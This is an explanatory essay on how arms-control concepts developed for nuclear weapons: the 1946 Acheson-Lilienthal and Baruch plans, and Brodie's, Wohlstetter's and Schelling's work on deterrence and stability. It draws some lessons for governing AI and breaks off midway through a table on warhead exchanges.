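# Building arms-control concepts for new weapons before doctrine exists: nuclear, space and cyber weapons, and AI

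## What do capability, doctrine and arms control mean here?

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It requires governments to have some idea of how to deter a weapon's use, check that a rival is keeping to a limit, and reassure that rival in a crisis. New weapons have usually appeared before anyone had worked out those ideas. This happened with nuclear weapons, then with weapons for use in space, then with cyber weapons (software that damages or disrupts an opponent's computers). Governments and researchers now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI).

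The atomic bomb is the clearest case. The United States tested one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities on 6 and 9 August. Nobody in Washington had settled what the weapon was for beyond the current war. President Harry Truman, in the *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* (1945), promised only "further consideration" of how atomic power might help to keep the peace. The historian Michael Gordin, in *Endings*, the first chapter of *Five Days in August*, traces how people changed what they meant when they asked whether the bomb would "work". Before Hiroshima, they meant that it would explode. Afterwards, they meant that it might shorten the war by a few months. They came to mean that it had ended the war only after Japan accepted terms on 14 August.

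### Borrowed and fitted doctrine

A capability is a weapon or system that works well enough to use, whether or not anyone has decided how to use it. Doctrine is a government's official account of what a weapon is for and when and how the government would use it. A capability can exist without a doctrine, just as a shop can run a security camera for years without a written policy on what the camera watches and who may see the recordings. The capability–doctrine lag is the time between a working capability and a settled doctrine written for it.

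But some doctrine usually exists during the lag. A government that has no theory for a new weapon falls back on the doctrine for an older one. The atomic bomb was dropped from an aeroplane, so the doctrine first applied to it was strategic bombing, the idea that air forces can win a war by destroying the industry and cities behind the enemy's armies. American airmen had been developing their ideas about air power for decades. The official history by the USAF Historical Division (1955) covers the Army's air doctrine from 1917 to 1941.

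The order to use the atomic bomb reads like an order for a bombing campaign. Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, named four cities and told the air force to drop the first "special bomb" as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed, and to drop more "as soon as made ready" (US Department of Energy, *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*). Gordin argues that many of the people handling the weapon saw it as a better firebomb that needed fewer aircraft, although those close to the scientists thought it was special from the start. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Revolt of the Admirals* reports that after the surrender, the air force's leaders stressed how much the conventional raids had destroyed.

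Planning for the next war ran along the same lines. By 30 August 1945 some part of the US military had mapped atomic targets in the Soviet Union, still an ally, as Restricted Data's *Targeting the USSR in August 1945* (2012) shows. (The blog is the work of the historian Alex Wellerstein.) Two weeks later Major General Lauris Norstad sent Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, an estimate of how many bombs the country needed. Restricted Data goes through the sum:

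- The minimum plan covered fifteen cities at a little under three bombs each, which makes 39.
- Ten more bombs were for enemy bases in the Western hemisphere, and another ten for cutting off the battlefield, for instance by closing the Suez Canal. That makes 59.
- Wartime experience suggested that only 48 per cent would do their job. Dividing 59 by 0.48 gives 123.

The same method gave a total of 466 bombs for a larger plan covering 66 cities. The United States then had material for one or two. The planners ranked cities by what they produced, so the list of fifteen included Baku, which had 61 per cent of Soviet crude oil, but not Leningrad. Groves called the totals excessive, but only because he thought one bomb would destroy a city. Wellerstein argues that "strategic" still had its Second World War meaning here and that nobody was yet planning for deterrence. That seems right for September,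 but by November Norstad, reporting with Generals Carl Spaatz and Hoyt Vandenberg, was treating an atomic stockpile as a deterrent. The three generals also noted that secrecy had kept the Air Staff from devising any plan for using the weapon.

A fitted doctrine is one that a government writes for the weapon itself. Parts of it can appear very early. On 10 August 1945, Groves told the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb might be ready in a week. Marshall wrote back on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority, which field commanders had not needed to start firebombing. The President and the Bomb publishes the memo as *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*.

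The rest took far longer, partly by choice. In September 1948 the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, considered whether to write a policy on using atomic weapons and recommended against it. *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* argued that nobody could foresee the next war and that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster." The staff also expected the military to plan to use the bomb anyway, worried that a public debate would raise a moral question at a bad moment, and wanted the Soviets never to suspect that Washington might hold back. The paper left the decision to use the bomb to the president, but did not settle when, how or against what. It also described the bomb as the main counterweight to Soviet power in Europe, so the staff were relying on deterrence while declining to write a doctrine of it. Slow thinking therefore explains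 only part of the lag.

The question stayed open. An official *Outline of Issues Raised by Dr. Bush's Letter of 20 December 1948* still asked under what circumstances and against what objectives the United States would use the bomb. A 1952 staff study, printed in the State Department's documentary series FRUS (1952), still used the 1948 paper as its background.

So the lag is usually the time between a borrowed doctrine and one fitted to the weapon, and the borrowed one may never quite go away. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's post on the blog Restricted Data pointed out that later American war plans still targeted the hundred or so largest Soviet urban-industrial complexes for their value to the war effort.

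### Deterrence, verification and confidence-building

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain. Suppose that a tram ticket costs 3 euros, the fine for travelling without one is 60 euros, and an inspector boards one tram in ten. Dodging the fare then costs 6 euros on average, so a passenger who does the sum buys a ticket. The fine deters only if passengers believe that inspectors will check tickets and fine only those without one. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that a government must likewise show that it will carry out its threat if, and only if, the other side does what the government has forbidden.

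Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether parties are keeping an agreement. If two flatmates agree to cap their electricity use, they can collect evidence by reading the meter together each month. It is harder to judge whether a high reading means that one of them is secretly using a heater or that the month was cold.

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, observation or a hotline, that makes states less likely to misread each other's actions without limiting their weapons. Similarly, a neighbour who warns the street before letting off fireworks can still let off just as many, but people are less likely to mistake the bangs for gunshots.

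These ideas need not develop together, and they can conflict. As Jervis explains it, deterrence theory is concerned with wars that start because a threat was missing or not believed, while arms control is concerned with wars that start because a reassurance was missing or not believed. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of both fields, advised states in his work on deterrence to show that they would not back down, and in his work on arms control to show that they would not attack. A state can in theory do both, but Jervis notes that the two kinds of advice often contradict each other in practice.

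### What arms control is for

Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the standard account in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, gives their three aims:

1. to make war less likely;
2. to limit its scope and violence if it comes;
3. to cut the political and economic costs of preparing for it.

Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations writing in the same years, had a similar list that included a moral entry, because he held that preparing for war is wrong in itself.

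One agreement can serve all three aims. Doty (1991), in *Arms Control*, offers the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, as the model case. But the aims can conflict. Moving missiles from fixed sites on land to submarines makes them harder to destroy, which weakens the temptation to strike first, but it may be expensive. Larsen writes that most analysts rank preventing war first, and adds that arms control could even lead states to agree to more weapons of some kinds if the increase made a crisis safer.

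That possibility separates arms control from disarmament, which is the reduction or abolition of weapons as an end in itself. Disarmers have generally held that armaments are a major cause of war, so fewer is better. Arms controllers care about the number of weapons only because of its effect on war and its cost. The split was bitter at first. Larsen recounts that in the early 1960s many disarmers regarded Schelling and Halperin as traitors. In practice the two approaches overlap. The United States, for example, joined the conventions abolishing chemical and biological weapons because it had decided that keeping them would not make it safer.

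The historian John Maurer thinks even this contrast is incomplete. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he separates three purposes, each based on a different view of why wars start. People who blame arms industries and military lobbies want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that favor whoever strikes first want stability, and Schelling and Halperin belong to this group. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning agreements that restrain those states. The naval limits between the world wars, for example, held Japan to six-tenths of American or British strength. Scholars have not agreed on the causes of war, so Maurer sees no way to say which purpose is correct. He finds that successful agreements have usually served several at once. So "cooperation" in the definition of arms control describes what states do together, which they may do for entirely competitive reasons.

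Schelling and Halperin also held that arms control and national military strategy should have substantially the same aims. This is hard to apply to a new weapon if a government has no settled strategy for it, because its negotiators can hardly tell which limits would help the country and which would harm it.

### Four dates for comparing weapons

Four dates put the histories of different weapons on one scale:

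- the first working capability;
- the first developed concept for deterring the weapon's use, verifying limits on it or reassuring a rival about it;
- the first official doctrine written for the weapon;
- the first agreement limiting it.

None of these is as crisp as it looks.

For the bomb, the natural date of capability is the summer of 1945. But the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, written in 1950, took atomic capability to include "both numbers and deliverability". The American stockpile did not pass a hundred bombs until 1948, so counting numbers as part of capability gives a later date and a shorter lag. 1945 still seems a reasonable date, because the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs that summer.

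The concept is the hardest to assign a date to. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars instead of winning them. The editor of the journal *Daedalus*, introducing an issue on arms control in the *Prefatory Note* (1960), thought that nobody could have assembled such a set of papers even a year earlier. These dates belong to different concepts, deterrence and arms control respectively, so anyone dating "the concept" has to state which one they mean.

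The 1948 paper is hard to classify as doctrine because it settled little beyond who would decide. It is better to count it as a refusal to write doctrine than as the first example. A signed treaty is easy to date, but Larsen stresses that arms control needs no treaty, inspectors or means of enforcement. In 1991 and 1992, for example, Washington and Moscow exchanged informal nuclear restraints through the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Such restraint leaves less evidence, so the fourth date, for agreements, will tend to be too late.

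### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Governance also lags behind civilian technologies, and one name scholars use for this is the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), the law professor Gary Marchant describes it as a problem in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance". He adds that regulators traditionally look at safety and efficacy, whereas new technologies raise other matters, such as privacy. This is much like borrowed doctrine, in that the existing rules were written for something else.

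If the problem is speed, quicker instruments might help. For AI, Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* recommends soft law, meaning codes and standards without legal force. But the article's own review of existing soft-law programmes, which used more than 100 criteria, found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised.

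The Collingridge dilemma, set out in 1980 by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, is a deeper problem. While a technology is young and a society could still steer it, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this happens because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products, spread it widely and arranged their affairs around it. A government that could legislate overnight would escape the pacing problem but still face this dilemma, because it would learn about the harms only after the technology was in use.

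Weapons fit the pattern with one difference. Everybody knows from the start that a bomb does harm, but not how rivals will respond to it or which limits would calm them. In September 1945, a limit on American bombs would have meant giving up one or two, but planners were still ranking cities by oil and steel. By 1966, when the stockpile peaked at over 32,000 warheads according to Restricted Data, theorists understood far better what made the weapons dangerous, but the vastly larger amount of hardware made that knowledge harder to act on.

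*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this bind is not a true dilemma, and Collingridge also offered ways around it: keep several technical options open, prefer decisions that people can later correct, and stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling draw out the further point that a society may be able to avoid the big mistakes by learning from similar decisions about other technologies, even without detailed knowledge of the new one. If so, the record of nuclear, space and cyber weapons could guide choices about AI while AI remains poorly understood, provided that the decisions really are similar.

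## Why did the first plan to control atomic energy fail in 1946?

The United States had a detailed plan for the international control of atomic energy by 16 March 1946, eight months after the first atomic test. More than two years later, the National Security Council's staff declined to write a policy on using the bomb. In this case, ideas about verification came well before doctrine, but the plan still failed.

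### Warnings before the first test

Scientists began thinking about control while they were still building the bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies this period for lessons about AI, notes that Bohr's memorandum to Roosevelt warned of an arms race but gave no specifics on verification, the order of steps or what to do with existing weapons. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but Roosevelt came away mainly with the idea that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

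In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information, with inspections by an international organisation.

The best-known warning came five weeks before the first test, from seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Leo Szilard, who had lobbied the government to start a bomb programme in 1939. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged Washington to treat the use of the bomb as a matter of long-range policy, aimed above all at an agreement on international control (Vaynman, 2005). They warned that revealing the bomb without an immediate agreement would mean "a flying start" to an unlimited arms race (quoted in Arms Control Wonk,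 2011). If readers thought a race inevitable, they argued, the United States should still delay the start to lengthen its lead. Stimson and his advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, were not persuaded.

Much of the worry was about surprise attack. According to NuclearPolicy101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), officials assumed that at least one bomber would always get through, and that whoever attacked the other side's largest cities first would therefore win.

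### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States needed a proposal to take to it. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson gave the job to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. The others were Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. They expected only to list options, but after seven weeks they had agreed on a plan. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, though its formal title is *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

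Like most people, the consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but they unanimously rejected it. Much of the process is the same for making atomic power and atomic bombs, so inspectors would often have to judge a country's intentions. They would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and know the technology as well as the operators did, because they would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A single diffusion plant, which separates out the explosive form of uranium, would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. The inspections would also constantly call the host country's good faith into question, and any country that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat as well.

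They then looked for ways to make inspection easier:

1. Uranium was a bottleneck. No other natural material could sustain a chain reaction (thorium could help, but only alongside uranium), and rich deposits occurred only under special geological conditions. Control could therefore start at the mine.
2. Some activities were dangerous and some were safe. Mining uranium, making plutonium or enriched uranium, and developing atomic explosives were dangerous. Medical tracers and small research reactors were safe, as were certain power reactors under light supervision.
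3. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything dangerous, and would license countries to do the rest.

Under international ownership, inspectors would not have to judge what a country meant to do with its uranium. Only the Authority could run uranium mines, so any other mine would be a violation and a "red light" in itself, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority's staff would also do research, including research on explosives, so that they would be the first to know about new dangers and would have work worth doing.

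The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries because they did not think it could defend its plants against the host country. A government that seized those on its own soil would know that its rivals had similar ones. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, reproduced by Famous Trials, estimates that the government would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war, which would give others time to prepare. The main safeguard was therefore warning time, but the plan also included some deterrence, because a state that seized the plants on its soil would soon face rivals with bombs of their own.

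The plan had one technical weakness. The consultants classed some power reactors as safe because their fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with another isotope (a variant of the same element) that spoiled it as an explosive but not as a source of power. They admitted that a state could remove the added isotope, but thought it might need two or three years to make a few bombs after diverting a reactor. The State Department published the report on 28 March. By 9 April it had issued a clarification, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), from twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and one other consultant. The scientists wrote that building separation plants and processing enough material would probably take one to three years, but that a state with the plants already in place would need only some months. They concluded that others should not count on denaturing for even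 a year's delay unless they could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the reliance on denaturing misguided and think the planners could plausibly have known this. Their criticism is fairer for plutonium than for uranium, since most power reactors today run on uranium too dilute for a bomb. The error mattered because the consultants expected safe reactors to produce about half of all atomic power, which gave countries a reason to accept the scheme. But the main idea, international ownership of the mines and the dangerous plants, did not depend on denaturing.

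### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and rewrote parts of it. His speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), opened with "a choice between the quick and the dead". Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal five days later.

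| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them, but private firms have a larger role in mining and refining | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | The US gives them up at a stage still to be negotiated | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
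| Violations | Other states respond, alone or together | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack | Each state sets penalties in its own law |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |

Baruch made the veto the main issue. As a permanent member of the Security Council, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any UN action against itself. But Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought abolishing the veto would achieve little, and they seem to have been right. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would not settle that.

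The order of the steps was a harder problem. The United States wanted controls first and would give up its bombs at the end, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed at the start. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its laboratories while the United States went on making bombs, and the Americans could walk out once they had the information. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both immediately. If destruction came first, the United States would give up its bombs in exchange for a promise that nobody could yet check.

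The consultants had seen this difficulty but left it to the negotiators. Barnard and colleagues wrote that the sequence of the changeover might decide whether countries accepted the controls, but not whether the controls would work. The United States therefore came to the talks with a well-developed approach to verification but very little idea of how to reassure a rival during the changeover.

Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At the end of December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was enough to end the plan, since no scheme could work without Moscow.

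### Testing the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that the Soviet Union was determined to have its own bomb. Stalin fully committed to a Soviet weapon after August 1945 and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. He also said Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so the Soviet position was partly a response to the American one. The Soviet papers collected in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. However, historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

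The American monopoly made a deal less attractive to Washington. The army was demobilising fast, and the bomb seemed to be the main thing that could stop a Soviet advance in Europe. General Groves was also telling people that the Soviets would need about twenty years to catch up, though they tested a bomb in August 1949. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which by his account controlled 97 per cent of output in December 1945. Anyone who believed Groves would have seen little reason to trade the monopoly away.

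Baruch's amendments probably mattered less. Without them, the Soviets would still have faced most of what they objected to. The original report also allowed the United States to keep making bombs during the transition, which was *Pravda*'s complaint about the Baruch Plan. It made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, which meant sending foreign geologists into the Soviet Union. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, expected that any international authority would in reality be American, an objection that would have applied to either version. The amendments did make compromise harder, because Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was vital and could hardly back down afterwards.

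Secrecy damaged American thinking. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Bush, Conant and Szilard disagreed with Groves about how long the monopoly would last, but secrecy rules kept them from debating it properly. Still, openness may not have produced a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence on the Soviet programme might have made an American preventive strike more likely.

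An earlier start might have helped, although the talks themselves did not fail for lack of time. Six months passed without movement, and token debate continued into 1948. Stimson described the problem to Truman in April 1945, but officials did little serious work on control until after Hiroshima, when Stalin was already speeding up the Soviet project. If Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice in 1944, negotiations could have begun before either country had a bomb to protect. Nobody can test whether this would have worked, and an offer of openness might not have earned much trust, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the American project.

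Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They emphasize a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb in the Soviet Union. Satellites later eased this problem by letting states observe each other's territory without entering it. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have changed the result, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military equality between the two powers. Their conclusion seems right for 1946, because the dispute over which steps should come first and the Soviet refusal of inspectors would each have been hard to overcome on its own.

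### Lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine main lessons for governing AI and other powerful technologies, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

They argue that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is alarming enough. The United States did formally propose putting dangerous atomic work under an international authority. But by their own account, support for the plan was thin. Baruch preferred no deal to a substantial concession, and Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. A government's adoption of a plan is therefore weak evidence that it would carry the plan out.

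They also want technical experts at the centre of policymaking. Bush and Conant's forecast that the American monopoly would last four years was far better than Groves's forecast of twenty, and the consultants could not have written their report without Oppenheimer. But Oppenheimer also suggested denaturing. Other scientists helped correct the public's impression of it within two weeks, which is a reason to consult many experts and let them disagree in public.

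The warning about secrecy is well supported, at least for the American side. The advice to win over the public is harder to apply. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. A smaller suggestion is that officials close to leaving office may be the ones to approach with idealistic policies, but this rests mainly on Stimson and Secretary of State James Byrnes.

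Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case and that AI differs from atomic energy in important ways. Private companies develop most AI, it is already in use across the economy, and outsiders would find it harder to verify what a country is doing with it. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a state has a second-strike force (weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate), whereas nobody can yet see a point at which better AI stops being an advantage. The 1946 plan also depended on uranium, which had no substitute, so a similar plan for AI would need an input that is equally hard to replace.

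Other writers have drawn simpler lessons from the episode. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes it as a sign that states are reluctant to give up sovereignty, even for the common good. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and cites the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. By then three countries had the bomb, and none had to give it up to join the agency. It is much less certain that the Soviet Union would have accepted a similar arrangement in 1946, when only the United States had bombs.

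## How were nuclear deterrence and strategic stability worked out?

After the 1946 talks failed to keep nuclear weapons out of national control, American strategists had to ask how two hostile states that both had the bomb could avoid using it. They took about fifteen years to work out an answer. Civilians at universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, did much of the thinking.

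### Brodie on retaliation

Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale in August 1945. According to *Brodie and the Bomb* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he had stopped working on sea power and started a book on nuclear strategy within days of the bombing of Hiroshima. A draft of *The Absolute Weapon*, by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), was ready by the following February.

Many of the scientists who built the bomb thought it favoured whoever attacked first. Oppenheimer called it "a weapon for aggressors". Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities and lost its own a few hours or days later would suffer more damage than any defeated country in history, and no victory could be worth that. Retaliation did not have to be certain to deter an attacker,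 who only had to face a good chance of it or believe there was one.

Brodie concluded that the "first and most vital step" for the United States was to ensure it could retaliate if attacked. His better-known line about averting wars instead of winning them follows from that. He also thought that a lead in numbers would matter fairly little if both sides could retaliate, but that the bomb would encourage aggression if one side could use it without fear of retaliation. Deterrence therefore depended on the ability to retaliate, which required more than owning bombs.

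The historian Wilson (2025) notes that Brodie did not use the word "deterrence" in his 1946 essays or develop the idea systematically. Lawyers who moved into nuclear policy brought the word from criminology in the early 1950s. Many American officials doubted that any threat would restrain the Soviet leadership. William Borden, then a law student at Yale, argued in 1946 that fear of punishment does not stop ordinary pickpockets and murderers, let alone a dictator. The view that retaliation could deter Moscow became more common among American commentators only after Stalin died in 1953.

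### Massive retaliation and its critics

The Eisenhower administration made the idea public policy in January 1954. In a New York speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1954) compared international security to the way towns deal with burglars. People lock their doors but do not post an armed guard in every home, because they rely on the police to catch and punish thieves. The United States would likewise spend less on defending every threatened place and rely mainly on its capacity to retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing".

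Money was a large part of the reason. Dulles put the cost of American security at over $50 billion a year, with a deficit of $11 billion projected for 1954. The speech arguably set out the first American doctrine fitted to nuclear weapons, eight and a half years after the first test, but it left open which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Dulles soon told reporters that he had never promised to retaliate instantly. TIME's *STRATEGY* quotes him as saying that the essential thing was "to have the capacity to retaliate instantly".

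*Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), reproduced by Teaching American History, argued that the threat of massive retaliation was a sure deterrent only while the United States had an atomic monopoly or a vast lead. A Soviet Union with enough bombs could answer American retaliation with its own, or prevent it by striking first. The critique also argued that the policy narrowed the president's choices, because a government that cut its army would more often have to choose between doing nothing and dropping an atomic bomb. It counted fifteen references to cost in the speech and replied that even an endless Korean War would be cheaper than an atomic one.

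William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, made the objection more general that November. A deterrent threat has to be credible, and he thought this one was not. It was hard to believe that the United States would sacrifice New York because Soviet troops had overrun West Berlin. As Wilson recounts, Kaufmann wanted the United States to match its response to the attack, which meant more soldiers and aircraft. This answered the credibility problem well, but it brought back the expense that Dulles had been trying to avoid.

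### Would the bombers survive?

Kaufmann asked whether the United States would choose to retaliate, while the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter asked whether it would still be able to after a surprise attack. His group had spent several years studying how well American bomber bases would survive one. Wohlstetter (1958) put the argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which the journal *Foreign Affairs* printed in January 1959.

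Wohlstetter argued that only a second-strike force, one that could survive an attack and retaliate, would deter an attack. The common view was that deterrence became automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter pointed out that the bombers would first have to survive the attack, and that each would have about one chance in a million of doing so, even if they were kept at ten separate sites in very strong shelters.

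Such a force had to clear six hurdles:

1. operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents;
2. survive the attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
5. get past the enemy's defences;
6. destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

If 80 per cent of the weapons got over each of the last five hurdles, only a third would get over all of them. Measures that helped with one hurdle could also make another harder. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile were hard to find, but getting an order to them was also difficult, and their small warheads would do less damage to a sheltered population. Spreading bombers over more bases made them somewhat safer, but a missile costing sixteen million dollars might still destroy a squadron costing perhaps half a billion over five years. Allowing for missiles that failed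 or missed, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at about ten to one.

The United States was then preparing to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe in response to Soviet rockets. Wohlstetter thought they would be a poor deterrent. They were so close to the Soviet Union that Soviet forces could hit them with more and larger weapons, more accurately and with less warning. But they would be very effective if the United States fired them first, so Soviet leaders might see them as preparation for an attack and feel pressed to strike before they could be used. He compared a world in which each side could disarm the other by firing first to a gun duel in the old West, where the only good hope of surviving was to draw first.

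Some of Wohlstetter's premises were too gloomy. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles at the start of the 1960s, so American bombers were probably safer than he feared. The distinction between striking first and striking second does not depend on those numbers, but it did not settle how many weapons were enough. The preface to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* drew the conclusion the air force would have liked, that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal".

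One remedy, launching bombers on warning, created a new danger because the other side could mistake the flight for an attack. A September 1956 report by Wohlstetter's group had recommended getting bombers into the air within minutes of a warning, and by October 1957 the air force was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. Because radar operators could be wrong, the bombers would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a further order. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) describes how quickly officials on both sides saw the danger. When the National Security Council heard about the procedure in April 1958, Dulles asked whether the Soviets might take such a flight for a real attack. The same month, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined two bomber fleets, both launched on false alarms, meeting over the Arctic and each concluding that war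 had begun.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling took up this problem in 1958. He worried more about two governments that wanted peace stumbling into war than about one government deciding to start a nuclear war. Most analysts had worried about a deliberate start, which he thought unlikely because the war would be so destructive.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of the other could build up until somebody attacked. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and each then has a reason to shoot in self-defence.

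To see whether rational people could end up there, he gave the outcomes values. These are the values for one side, and the other side's are the same in reverse:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Both sides like peace best. Suppose each has a known probability, P, of attacking through madness, a mistake or a technical failure even when it has decided not to. If P is 0.2 for both and the rival decides to hold back, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If P is 0.8, holding back is worth only 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

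Peace holds as long as the risk of accident, P, is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack and −h is the value of suffering one. The threshold therefore falls as the gain from surprise rises. Here h is 0.5, so the threshold is one half. If h were 0.9, a risk above one in ten would be enough to bring on an attack.

In this model, if the basic risk is large enough to make one side attack, both do. Otherwise, further layers of "he thinks we think he'll attack" make no difference. Schelling had expected each layer to add to the fear, but he got that result only by dropping the assumption that each side calculates its best move and supposing instead that each gets more nervous as the other does. If each side's alarm then rises by half of any rise in the other's, a scare fades, but if each side's alarm rises by more than the other's, the scare grows until one side attacks.

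That second model describes a system that either returns to balance after a shock or moves further from it. This is roughly what strategists came to mean by strategic stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Wilson traces the idea to the models of national income that Schelling had built as a young economist, and argues that other strategists attached it to basing plans they already favoured.

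If the danger comes from surprise attack, a state can gain by making itself visibly less able to launch one, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared this to two partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

### Why equal numbers can be stable or unstable

Counting weapons does not show whether a balance is stable in this sense. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) notes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

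To see why, suppose each side has 100 missiles at fixed sites that the other has located, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. The attacker aims only at missiles.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads aimed at each target | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Missiles the victim has left | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 |
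| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | 80 |

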